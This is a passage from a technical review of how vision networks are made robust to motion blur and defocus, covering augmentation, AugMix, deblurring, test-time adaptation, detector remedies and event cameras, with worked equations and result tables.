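Training on strong blur prepares a network for weaker blur much better than the reverse. In the 2016 study, a network tuned on sharp images and images with defocus of radius 4 gained only six points of accuracy under radius 8. A network tuned on sharp images and images with defocus of radius 8 gained four points under radius 4, but the loss from radius 4 was much smaller, so this gain recovered nearly half of it.

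Lébl and colleagues found that, on the animal images with blurs up to 15 pixels wide, training on every third blur size worked as well as training on every size. But a network whose training blurs stopped short of the largest test size lost almost all tolerance of blur that large. The training set can therefore skip sizes within the expected range as long as it includes the largest.

Aakanksha and Rajagopalan provide evidence from motion blur itself in *Improving Robustness of Semantic Segmentation to Motion-Blur using Class-Centric Augmentation*. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "car" or "road", to every pixel. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area covered by either, then averages the results over the classes.

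In one experiment, researchers trained a small segmentation network on one level of simulated camera shake at a time. When tested on the strongest of three levels, training on the mildest blur raised the score from 29.0 to only 39.1, while training on the strongest raised it to 58.6. When tested on the mildest level, the network trained on the strongest blur scored 64.1, close to the 65.1 of the network trained on the mildest.

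Training on the strongest blur alone lowered the score on sharp pictures from 70.1 to 64.5, but training on all three levels together lowered it only to 69.3. Training on all three also gave a higher score on the strongest blur, 61.5, than training on that level alone.

### Training without blurred pictures

Some methods are designed to make a network tolerate corruptions absent from its training data, which would be useful when the corruptions in deployment cannot be predicted.

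AugMix starts with simple operations, such as rotating a picture, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels. For each training picture $x$, a program builds three chains $g_1, g_2, g_3$ of one to three random operations each. It blends the three results using random weights $w_i$ that add up to one, then blends that mixture with the original:

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,g_i(x)$$

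Here $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Applying many operations in a row can make a picture unrecognisable, but blending gives varied pictures that stay closer to the original.

The program makes two such pictures and adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network for giving the original and the two blends different answers. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the network's probabilities for the three pictures and $\bar{p}$ their average. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

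$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\sum_{c} p_j(c)\,\ln\frac{p_j(c)}{\bar{p}(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for both blends. The average is 0.7 and the penalty is about 0.054. If all three probabilities were equal, the penalty would be zero.

AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error (CE) for motion blur from 84 to 66, which means plain error fell from about 66% to 52%. Error on sharp pictures also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. The starting CE is higher than the 78 quoted earlier because the AugMix paper used a ResNet-50 from a different training run. *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports a similar improvement from the lower starting point, from 78 to 59.

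Variety alone contributes little to this improvement. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied random chains of the same operations without the blending or the consistency loss, the CE for motion blur fell only from 84 to 82. On ImageNet-P's motion-blur sequences, AugMix also reduced how often the top label changed from frame to frame, from 62% to 30% of AlexNet's rate.

AugMix excludes blur, noise and other operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but its blends of shifted copies still resemble blur, as Sayed and Brostow noted. If all three chains only shift the picture, by displacements $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$, the formula above is a convolution whose kernel has weight $m$ at the centre and $(1-m)w_i$ at each $t_i$. This is a four-point motion-blur kernel, like the one produced by averaging too few video frames. Most chains do more than shift the picture, so the resemblance is only partial.

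DeepAugment creates varied training pictures by passing the originals through a neural network that outputs pictures. It randomly changes some of that network's weights and internal signals, for example by setting them to zero or flipping their signs. The resulting picture still shows the same object, but with distorted textures and colours. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one built to compress pictures and one to increase their resolution. They made a distorted copy of the whole training set with each network, then trained the classifier on both copies and the originals.

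The network seems to learn different things from the two copies. Training with the resolution network's copy alone lowered the CE for motion blur from 78 to 71, and the compression network's copy alone lowered it to 73, but using both lowered it to 65. Adding AugMix brought it down to 50, a plain error of about 39%, even though the network never trained on deliberately blurred pictures.

### Training on blur from an attack

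Training could also use the adversarial blur described in the previous section. Guo and colleagues trained the network Inception-ResNet-v2 on 1.1 million ordinary ImageNet pictures, and again on a set of 1.3 million that included 0.2 million pictures blurred by their attack. The network's top-1 error on ImageNet-C's motion blur fell from 73.0% to 53.2%.

They take this as strong evidence that the attack makes networks more robust to blur, but they report no version trained on 0.2 million pictures with ordinary blur. Any blur augmentation might have produced much of the improvement. They could have used the equal-weight blur from their deblurring experiments as a control. They also don't report accuracy on sharp pictures in this test, so any loss there is unknown.

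The starting error is also high. ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, averages about 61% error on the same corruption, and DeepAugment with AugMix cuts that to 39% without any attack. This experiment doesn't show that searching for the most harmful blur is worth the extra computation it takes for every picture.

### Blurring one class at a time

Ordinary blur augmentation applies one kernel to the whole picture, whereas a passing car streaks across a still street. Segmentation datasets come with an outline of every object, which makes it possible to blur objects separately. For half of the training pictures, Aakanksha and Rajagopalan choose a random set of the classes present, such as cars and people, and blur only those. If $S$ is the sharp picture, $M$ a mask that is 1 on the chosen classes and 0 elsewhere, and $k$ a camera-shake kernel, the training picture is

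$$B = k*(M\cdot S) + (1 - k*M)\cdot S$$

The blurred mask $k*M$ is the fraction of the exposure during which the moving object covers each pixel. At a pixel just outside the car's outline where this fraction is 0.3, the result is 30% car and 70% road. Just inside the outline, the formula fills the remainder with car instead of the hidden road, because the photograph doesn't contain what was behind the car. If the program chooses all the classes, the whole picture blurs, as in camera shake.

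The table gives mIoU for DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network tested on the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC, and Segformer, a vision transformer tested on the street scenes of Cityscapes. The blur covers the whole picture and is the strongest of the three levels, up to about 15 pixels.

| Training | DeepLabv3+, sharp | DeepLabv3+, blurred | Segformer, sharp | Segformer, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
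| Sharp pictures only | 77.2 | 36.5 | 81.0 | 62.5 |
| Fine-tuning on blurred pictures | 67.4 | 63.9 | 79.8 | 76.0 |
| Whole-picture blur on half the pictures | 74.6 | 60.3 | 79.6 | 74.1 |
| Class-centred blur on half the pictures | 76.5 | 66.0 | 81.1 | 76.0 |

Class-centred blur had a clear advantage with DeepLabv3+. With Segformer, it did no better on blurred images than plain fine-tuning, though it kept more accuracy on sharp ones.

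Part of the advantage of class-centred blur with DeepLabv3+ may come from the starting weights. When Aakanksha and Rajagopalan trained the network with class-centred blur from random weights instead of a trained network's weights, it scored 61.5 on the strongest blur, close to the 60.3 for whole-picture blur. If the whole-picture version also started from random weights, blurring by class added little by itself.

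The numerical tests also don't include the case the method was designed for, an object moving through a still scene. For that case, the paper compares example outputs on frames from GoPro and another deblurring dataset, where the class-centred network picked out people more consistently.

Training on blurred images restores less accuracy in segmentation than in classification. Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned a segmentation network on defocused images and raised its mIoU under the strongest blur from 23.1 to 43.0, still far below its 68.2 on sharp images. A segmentation network must find an object's boundary, which blur smears, as well as identify the object, while a classifier only has to identify it.

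### Whether large-scale pretraining is enough

Large pretraining collections contain far more varied photographs than ImageNet, probably including many blurry ones, so networks that learn from them might tolerate blur without special training. The DeepAugment study can be used to compare the effects of more data and more augmentation on the same networks. The table gives top-1 error, with the motion-blur figures converted from CE.

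| Network and training | Sharp | Motion blur | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 61.3% | 37.4 points |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on 21,000 classes | 22.4% | 53.4% | 31.0 points |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 39.3% | 15.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 20.7% | 51.9% | 31.2 points |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures | 17.8% | 43.2% | 25.4 points |
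| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 33.0% | 12.9 points |

As of 2020, pretraining on about 1,000 times as many labelled images helped networks with both sharp and blurred images, but augmentation helped much more with blur.

Encoders have improved a great deal since then. SigLIP 2's error is about 24% on motion blur and 11% on sharp pictures, according to the rough estimate given earlier. It therefore makes fewer mistakes on blurred pictures than the augmented ResNeXt-101. But blur raises both models' error by nearly the same amount, about 13 points, so an encoder like SigLIP 2 may still benefit from blur training.

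*DINO-Detect* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a large pretrained encoder with blur training to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. Motion blur erases the faint, fine-grained traces left by image generators, which many detectors use to identify generated images.

They froze a seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 encoder and trained only small networks on top of it. The teacher network learned the task from sharp pictures. The student network then learned from blurred copies to reproduce the teacher's features and answers for the sharp originals. AugMix's consistency loss has a similar purpose, but here the teacher stays fixed and only the student changes.

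They tested it on real photographs with motion blur and an equal number of AI-generated images made from prompts describing blurred scenes. Their detector was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the next best. Some older detectors did worse than guessing. The test doesn't fully match the problem they describe, because a generator may leave fine traces in a finished image of a blurred scene, whereas real movement during an exposure would smear them.

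On pictures from social media, accuracy averaged 95.6% without blur and 88.4% with motion blur. Other blurs lowered it further, to between 76.3% (Gaussian) and 83.4% (radial), even though the training included some defocus. So robustness to one type of blur only partly transferred to others, despite the large encoder.

The rival detectors use other encoders, so we can't tell from the ten-point lead how much the blur training contributed. One result suggests that the encoder itself helped. Shen and colleagues compared attention maps, which show how strongly each image patch draws on the others, for sharp and blurred copies of the same picture. The similarity stayed above 0.7 for their detector under strong blur, but fell below 0.3 for several others under mild blur. The blur training can't have caused this stability if the maps come from the frozen encoder.

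Stable attention doesn't guarantee correct answers. Two other detectors had fairly stable attention but scored only 42.7% and 54.7% on the blurred test set. Researchers could measure what blur training adds to a modern encoder by training two identical classifiers on its frozen features, one with only sharp pictures and one with a mixture of sharp and blurred pictures, and comparing them on real blurry photographs.

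## Deblurring, adapting the model and changing the camera

Training on blurred pictures happens before a classifier goes into use. Once the classifier is in use, a program can deblur each picture before classifying it, or adapt the network to the pictures it receives. A different camera or shutter can also prevent some of the blur.

### Why deblurring has no unique answer

Deblurring means estimating the sharp picture $S$ from the blurred picture $B$. Even someone who knows the exact kernel $k$ and has a picture without noise can't always recover $S$. As the transfer function showed, a straight eight-pixel blur turns stripes that repeat every eight pixels into an even grey. Let $s$ be such a pattern, which brightens and darkens the picture by equal amounts, so that $k*s = 0$. For any strength $a$,

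$$k*(S + a\,s) = k*S + a\,(k*s) = k*S$$

A plain wall and the same wall with faint stripes therefore give identical blurred photographs. A problem is ill-posed if many answers fit the data, or if a tiny change in the data can greatly change the answer. Deblurring is ill-posed in both ways. Near the zeros of the transfer function, a little contrast survives, but restoring it also amplifies the noise.

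An unknown kernel adds to the ambiguity. Any blurred photograph could be a perfectly sharp photograph of a blurred poster.

Deblurring programs choose among the possible answers by making assumptions about what photographs look like. A common method is to find the picture that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_S\ \|k*S - B\|^2 + \lambda R(S)$$

The first term is small if blurring $S$ again reproduces $B$. The penalty $R(S)$ is large for pictures that don't look like ordinary photographs, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Most penalties would be smaller for the plain wall. Deblurring networks instead learn their assumptions from pairs of blurred and sharp pictures.

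Deblurring can raise accuracy even though, like any processing step, it can't add information about the label. A classifier trained on sharp pictures may be unable to use the information left in a blurred picture until deblurring makes it look more like the training data.

### Deblurring compared with fine-tuning

Vasiljevic and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They applied defocus blur of radius 8 and gave the true kernel to a 2011 deblurring method by Daniel Zoran and Yair Weiss. The table gives top-5 accuracy.

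| Pictures | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Original VGG-16 | 90.60% |
| Blurred | Original VGG-16 | 61.57% |
| Deblurred | Original VGG-16 | 87.00% |
| Blurred | Fine-tuned on sharp pictures and four defocus sizes | 87.15% |
| Blurred | Fine-tuned on defocus of radius 8 only | 88.3% |

Deblurring recovered 88% of the lost accuracy. With 10,000 pictures, the standard error of each rate is about 0.3 points, so deblurring and mixed fine-tuning are tied. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison for deblurring because its training also assumed a known blur. It scored 1.3 points higher.

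The deblurring program took about four minutes per picture on a graphics processor, or 139 days for ImageNet's whole validation set. Fine-tuning doesn't increase the time a network needs for each picture. The test also favoured deblurring, since a real camera adds noise after the blur and doesn't supply the kernel.

### Modern restoration scored by recognition

Today's deblurring networks take seconds or less, but they often work poorly on unfamiliar blur. Gao, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Deblurring*, trained the restoration network Restormer on one dataset at a time. On RealBlur's photographs, it scored 32.09 dB after training on RealBlur but only 28.96 dB, or about twice the squared error, after training on GoPro. They attribute much of this gap to the direction of the blur, which is mostly horizontal in GoPro and mostly vertical in RealBlur.

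Fewer studies measure whether a classifier recognises the restored picture. *UniRestore* (2025) did so for several restorers, including diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing noise. The researchers degraded 20,000 ImageNet pictures with 15 effects, including blur, noise and bad weather. They then restored the pictures and classified them with networks trained only on clean ones. They measured picture quality on a separate set of photographs with the same degradations.

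| Restorer | Made for | Picture quality | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 51.75% | 67.65% |
| DiffBIR, diffusion | Appearance | 22.76 dB | 59.30% | 68.05% |
| NAFNet | Appearance | 22.23 dB | 60.35% | 70.80% |
| DiffUIR, diffusion | Appearance | 23.79 dB | 62.35% | 72.10% |
| PromptIR | Appearance | 23.90 dB | 65.25% | 73.90% |
| URIE | Recognition | 17.72 dB | 66.65% | 73.95% |
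| UniRestore, diffusion | Both | 24.32 dB | 71.65% | 77.05% |
| Clean pictures | | | 72.80% | 78.70% |

A restorer's picture quality is a poor predictor of how much it helps recognition. URIE has by far the worst picture quality but the second-best accuracy. DiffBIR's pictures are five decibels closer to the originals than URIE's, yet they raised the vision transformer's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

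UniRestore's training included a penalty for every picture that a ResNet-50 misclassified after restoration. It recovered 95% of that network's lost accuracy, but only 85% for the vision transformer, which was not used in training. On CUB, a set of bird photographs absent from its training data, it recovered 82% for both. The results pool all 15 degradations, so the gain on motion blur alone could be larger or smaller. UniRestore was also compared only with other restoration methods. Fine-tuning a classifier on the degraded pictures, which matched deblurring in 2016, might have done as well.

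More recent work makes task-driven restoration faster and more accurate. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026) reports a classification accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 67.2% for EDTR, the previous best method of this type. Its method takes one diffusion step and 0.22 seconds. *TaskTok* (2026) encodes a picture as a short list of numerical codes, or tokens, and restores only those that matter for the task. It also classified more accurately than EDTR and ran 8.3 times faster.

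The strongest recent evidence against deblurring pictures before analyzing them comes from a different task, finding keypoints, which are distinctive spots such as corners that a program can locate again in another picture of the same scene. Under the heaviest motion blur tested in *SSMB* (Zhao, Bellavia and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary detector called SuperPoint found 52.8% of its keypoints again. Deblurring raised this to 58.2%, the best result for any ordinary detector after deblurring. A detector trained on blurred pictures reached 77.2% without deblurring.

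Zhao and colleagues attribute the 19-point gap to false detail added by the deblurrers, but part of it arises because the ordinary detectors were not trained on blurred pictures. Deblurring helped SuperPoint overall but lowered the score of another detector, LF-Net, from 56.8% to about 54.8%. Both deblurrers date from 2018 or 2019, so a newer one might narrow the gap.

### When invented detail misleads a classifier

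A restorer trained to produce realistic pictures has to fill in detail that the blur erased. *HalluGen* (2025) creates false details on purpose to test restoration methods. One type fits the camera's measurement but differs from the true scene, as the faint stripes on the wall do. Blurring the restored picture again and comparing it with the photograph can't reveal these details, because the two images match exactly.

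The diffusion deblurrer of Gao and colleagues shows that a convincing picture can be far from the original. On GoPro, it beat the conventional network MISC-Filter on several automatic measures of how natural a picture looks. But its peak signal-to-noise ratio was 25.21 dB against MISC-Filter's 34.10, which means nearly eight times the squared error. Not all of that error is invented detail, since slight softening or misalignment also lowers the ratio.

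Feather detail invented by a restoration model does little harm if the classifier only has to tell a bird from a lorry, but it can cause misclassification if two species differ mainly in a wing pattern that the blur has erased. The restoration model may fill in the pattern that was most common in its training data, and the classifier will then label the bird accordingly. *TaskTok* makes a similar point about EDTR, whose sharper details can be irrelevant to the task or even misleading.

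False detail may also raise the classifier's confidence. Blur made VGG-16's predictions less certain, which is a useful warning. Deblurring could remove that warning by producing a sharp picture of the wrong species, so the system should also check the classifier's confidence on the blurred original.

### Replacing the normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network, while the network is in use, to unlabelled pictures. The simplest form changes batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that standardises each filter's outputs by subtracting a mean $\mu$ and dividing by a standard deviation $\sigma$, both measured on the training pictures. Blur weakens the outputs of filters that detect fine detail, so the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer match those outputs.

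Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mixed the stored statistics (subscript $s$) with fresh ones from $n$ test pictures (subscript $t$):

$$w = \frac{n}{N+n} \qquad\qquad \bar{\mu} = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t \qquad\qquad \bar{\sigma}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2$$

The stored statistics count as much as $N$ test pictures would. Suppose a filter's mean output is 10 on the training pictures and 6 on blurred ones, and $N = 16$. One test picture with a mean of 6 lowers the estimated mean only to 9.8, while 32 such pictures lower it to 7.3.

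On ImageNet-C, the method cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 71.4 with one picture, 65.0 with eight, and 62.2 with all 50,000 pictures of the same corruption and severity. With all 50,000, top-1 accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Without the stored statistics ($N = 0$), the network needed about eight pictures to beat its unadapted version. The method also helped networks already trained for robustness, cutting the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix from 53.6 to 45.4.

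Normalisation can undo only part of what motion blur does. If the blur halves a filter's outputs, dividing by a standard deviation half as large restores them, but normalisation cannot recover outputs that the blur has reduced to zero.

### Adapting by minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and used the network's own uncertainty as a training signal. The entropy of a prediction is

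$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. If there are two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.50. For each batch of test pictures, the program does the following:

1. It normalises the outputs of every filter with the batch's own mean and standard deviation.
2. It multiplies each normalised output by a scale $\gamma$, adds a shift $\beta$, and classifies the pictures.
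3. It adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the average entropy, and uses the new values for the next batch.

The program updates only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. This limits the damage from a bad update, which can happen because the program has no labels and rewards confident answers even when they are wrong.

Tent's average error on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the normalisation statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on adversarial noise. Tent beat that network on motion blur and every other corruption except noise.

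Later results for motion blur suggest a smaller benefit from minimising entropy. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), recomputing the normalisation statistics gave 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C's motion blur, and Tent, which also minimises entropy, gave 86.5%. When the same blur returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 86.7%, so adapting to those corruptions had barely changed its performance on motion blur.

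*DOME* (2026) combined entropy minimisation with extra training on simulated image domains. It reached 64.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C's motion blur and 66.7% over all corruptions, slightly above DeYO, another adaptation method, at 66.4%. The simulated domains didn't include ImageNet-C's corruptions, but part of the accuracy may come from the extra training rather than from adaptation.

### Small and mixed batches

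Adaptation works best when many images share the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C's corruptions and severities together, re-estimating the batch-normalization statistics lowered ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Statistics averaged over fog, noise and blur don't fit any of them well.

A batch can be mixed even when every photograph in it has motion blur. Horizontal and vertical streaks weaken different filters, so a batch containing both gives intermediate statistics that suit neither. Adaptation is therefore likely to work better for a camera vibrating steadily on a production line than for a phone app that receives unrelated snapshots.

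Single pictures are a particular problem for Tent. It can lower the entropy of one prediction by giving all the probability to the class that already scores highest, which makes the network more confident but not more accurate. On CIFAR-10-C, *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found that Tent's accuracy didn't rise steadily with batch size, although accuracy with fresh statistics alone did.

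Adaptation can also make a network worse if its initial predictions are poor. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to adapt a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Newer methods address some of these failures. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) adapts to one picture at a time using the geometry of the classifier. *MixTTA* (2026) corrects the features using statistics from the current pictures rather than a fixed target. It reports gains at ImageNet-C's highest severity, both with single pictures and with batches that mix all 15 corruptions.

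Adaptation may have less to correct after large-scale pretraining. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing the batch statistics of the network pretrained on billions of Instagram pictures lowered its mean corruption error only from 51.7 to 51.6, and raised a larger version's error from 45.7 to 47.3. Most vision transformers normalise each picture separately, so they have no stored batch statistics to replace, but a method like Tent can still adjust their scales and shifts.

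### Five remedies for an object detector

Sayed and Brostow compared deblurring, adaptation and blur training within one system. They used Faster R-CNN, a detector that draws a box around each object and names it, and the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset. They proposed five reasons why camera motion might harm detection and tested a remedy for each:

1. The picture may be too blurred to use, so a network deblurs it first. This was about 12 times slower.
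2. Blur may remove detail in one direction but not the other. A method called Squint shrinks the picture along the main directions of blur and reverses the change in the network's features. Sayed and Brostow gave it the true kernel.
3. Blurred pictures differ from the training data. The remedies were AugMix during training and the mixed statistics of Schneider and colleagues during testing, with $N = 16$ and one picture at a time.
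4. The boxes drawn for sharp pictures may be wrong for blurred ones. Centring each kernel keeps an object's average position in the middle of its box. Enlarging the box covers every place the object occupied during the exposure.
5. The blurs may be too varied for one network. Three specialists handle long exposures with different kinds of camera motion, and a fourth network handles short exposures and sharp pictures. A small extra network chooses between them and was right 93% of the time.

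The Squint network, the networks with corrected boxes and the specialists were also trained on blurred pictures. The table gives mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, on 5,000 photographs. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. Each fraction is the share of the simulated camera path that the exposure included. The scores seem to be for a camera that moves back and forth, because the specialist for that motion does best at the longest exposures.

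| Remedy | Sharp | 1/25 of path | 1/5 of path | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 51.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 |
| Deblurring | 55.5 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 6.3 |
| Mixed normalisation statistics | 52.1 | 46.5 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| AugMix | 59.3 | 53.1 | 20.7 | 8.2 |
| Blur training, kernels not centred | 55.9 | 53.8 | 40.8 | 25.7 |
| Blur training, centred kernels | 56.5 | 54.9 | 46.9 | 31.4 |
| The same, with deblurring first | 53.9 | 51.5 | 40.4 | 15.9 |
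| Squint | 55.7 | 54.3 | 46.2 | 31.4 |
| Specialists | 58.6 | 56.6 | 47.7 | 35.9 |

The specialist networks performed best, and unlike the single blur-trained network, they lost no accuracy on sharp pictures. With enlarged boxes in both training and testing, they scored 43.8 on the full path, compared with 38.4 for a single network and 5.2 for the original detector.

On the full path, most of the improvement Sayed and Brostow report comes from ordinary blur augmentation, which several of their remedies share. Blur training without centred kernels raises the score by 21 points, centring adds 5.7 and specialisation adds another 4.6. Sayed and Brostow nevertheless conclude that correcting the boxes helped more than any other remedy.

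Deblurring nearly doubled the original detector's score at one-fifth of the path but barely helped on the longest blur. It halved the full-path score of a detector that had been trained on blurred pictures but not on the deblurrer's output.

On RealBlur's real photographs, the simplest option, a single blur-trained network with a version of AugMix that changes only pixel values, scored highest at 36.8, slightly above the best specialists' 36.4. Deblurring barely changed the original detector's score, from 29.0 to 28.8. On REDS, a set of averaged video frames, deblurring raised that detector's score from 24.4 to 31.8, close to the best specialists' 32.6. On GoPro's sharp frames, deblurring lowered the score from 35.9 to 10.6, a drop so large that a processing fault seems likely.

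### What carries over to classification

Classifiers don't output boxes, so correcting the boxes doesn't help them. Specialists also look less useful, since the VGG-16 tuned only on strong defocus barely beat the one tuned on a mixture and failed on sharp pictures. Choosing the wrong specialist could therefore lose far more accuracy than choosing the right one gains.

The advice not to deblur pictures for a blur-trained network probably carries over to classifiers, since they would face the same mismatch. The failure of the mixed statistics is harder to interpret, because they improved ResNet-50's average over all ImageNet-C corruptions even with one picture but didn't help this detector under motion blur. Measuring the statistics on 2,048 pictures with the same type of blur didn't help either, so the small sample can't be the only reason.

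### Shorter, steadier and coded exposures

A different exposure can record detail that no program could recover from a blurred picture. In the earlier example of a panning camera, shortening the exposure from 1/30 s to 1/250 s cut the smear from 5.8 pixels to 0.7 but increased the noise. A network trained on noisy images may benefit more from the shorter exposure than a standard one.

A camera can also take several short exposures, align them and add them up. Eight exposures of 1/240 s collect as much light as one of 1/30 s, and each has only 0.7 pixels of blur. The electronics add read noise eight times instead of once, so the total read noise is √8, or about 2.8, times as large. The camera also has to align the noisy pictures correctly.

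Stabilisation shifts the lens or sensor to counteract the camera's movement, but it can't remove blur caused by a moving subject. If it cancelled seven-eighths of the camera's movement in this example, it would reduce the smear to 0.7 pixels without any loss of light.

Coded exposure, proposed by Ramesh Raskar, Amit Agrawal and Jack Tumblin in 2006, makes blur easier to reverse by opening and closing the shutter in an irregular pattern during the exposure. Suppose a picture slides eight pixels, one per time step, and the shutter is open only for steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. An ordinary blur of this length would erase stripes that repeat every eight or every four pixels. With the coded shutter, they keep 35% and 20% of their contrast, respectively, so a deblurring program has something to restore.

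This code blocks three-eighths of the light, and restoring the weaker stripes amplifies noise fivefold. The program also needs the direction and speed of the movement. A coded streak looks like several overlapping copies, so a standard classifier may do no better on it than on ordinary blur until the program removes the streak.

*Moment-Reenacting* (2026) uses two pictures taken at the same time to reduce the ambiguity. One is a normal blurred exposure, and the other uses a rolling shutter, which distorts shapes but keeps local detail. Combining them gave better results than deblurring a single picture. In the examples, segmentation and depth estimates also improved, but the method needs special equipment.

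### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal whenever its brightness changes by a set amount, and each signal has a time stamp accurate to microseconds. Because the camera doesn't collect light over one shared exposure, fast movement produces many separate signals instead of a smear.

In *E-VLA*, Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) fitted a robot arm with a camera that records both ordinary pictures and events. A vision-language-action model, which turns pictures and a written instruction into movements, controlled the arm. The researchers added events either with an overlay, which colours each pixel where one of the most recent events occurred, or with an adapter, a small network that feeds event features into the picture encoder. None of the models trained on motion-blurred data. The table gives success rates for picking up an object and placing it in a cup.

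| Exposure | Pictures only | Overlay | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 ms | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 ms | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| 400 ms | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| 500 ms | 15% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% | 20% | 25% |

Events helped most at intermediate exposures. The test used ten positions, with one credit for picking up and one for placing at each, and the overlay raised the score at 300 ms from 8 to 18 out of 20. At 1,000 ms, it added only four credits, which could be chance. The test included no policy trained on blurred pictures, so it doesn't show whether events work better than blur augmentation.

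Events may be most valuable because they allow a short exposure in the dark. In very dim light (20 lux) with a 10 ms exposure, the robot, whose training had included dim scenes, never succeeded with pictures alone, but it succeeded 60% of the time with the overlay and 90% with the adapter. With training only in brighter light, the adapter reached 45%.

Converting the events into ordinary-looking pictures first lowered the success rate, as deblurring first can. The average over six light levels was 35.8% when these reconstructions were added, 47.5% with pictures alone and 94.2% with the adapter.

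Events record changes in brightness rather than colour or steady brightness. When the robot had to sort objects by colour, it often grasped them correctly but put them in the wrong cup. A classifier would have the same difficulty with classes that differ mainly in colour, so it would need an ordinary picture as well.

### Rejecting or retaking a picture

Sometimes it is best to replace a blurred picture by taking another. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest doing this when the classifier's confidence is low. A higher confidence threshold prevents more errors but rejects more usable pictures.

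Suppose 70% of pictures are sharp and classified with 90% accuracy, while the other 30% are blurred and classified with 60% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 81%. If a filter rejects 80% of the blurred pictures and 10% of the sharp ones, whether or not the model classifies them correctly, the system keeps 69% of the pictures and classifies 87% of those correctly.

The filter's reliability depends on its warning signal. VGG-16's entropy rose sharply under defocus, but the compressed vision-language model described earlier was almost fully confident even when it was wrong. Entropy is also less reliable after adaptation with Tent, which is designed to lower it.

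A separate blur detector avoids this problem. The small network that chose between Sayed and Brostow's specialists ran ten times faster than the object detector and could also reject pictures. A gyroscope needs even less computation, since the camera's rotation during the exposure predicts the length of the smear, but it can't detect a moving subject. Neither method measures whether the classifier could have recognised the object despite the blur.

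Rejecting blurred images works well for someone photographing a plant, who can hold the phone still and try again. But a robot that films 30 frames a second and rejects every frame during a half-second turn loses 15 frames in a row, just when its view is changing fastest.
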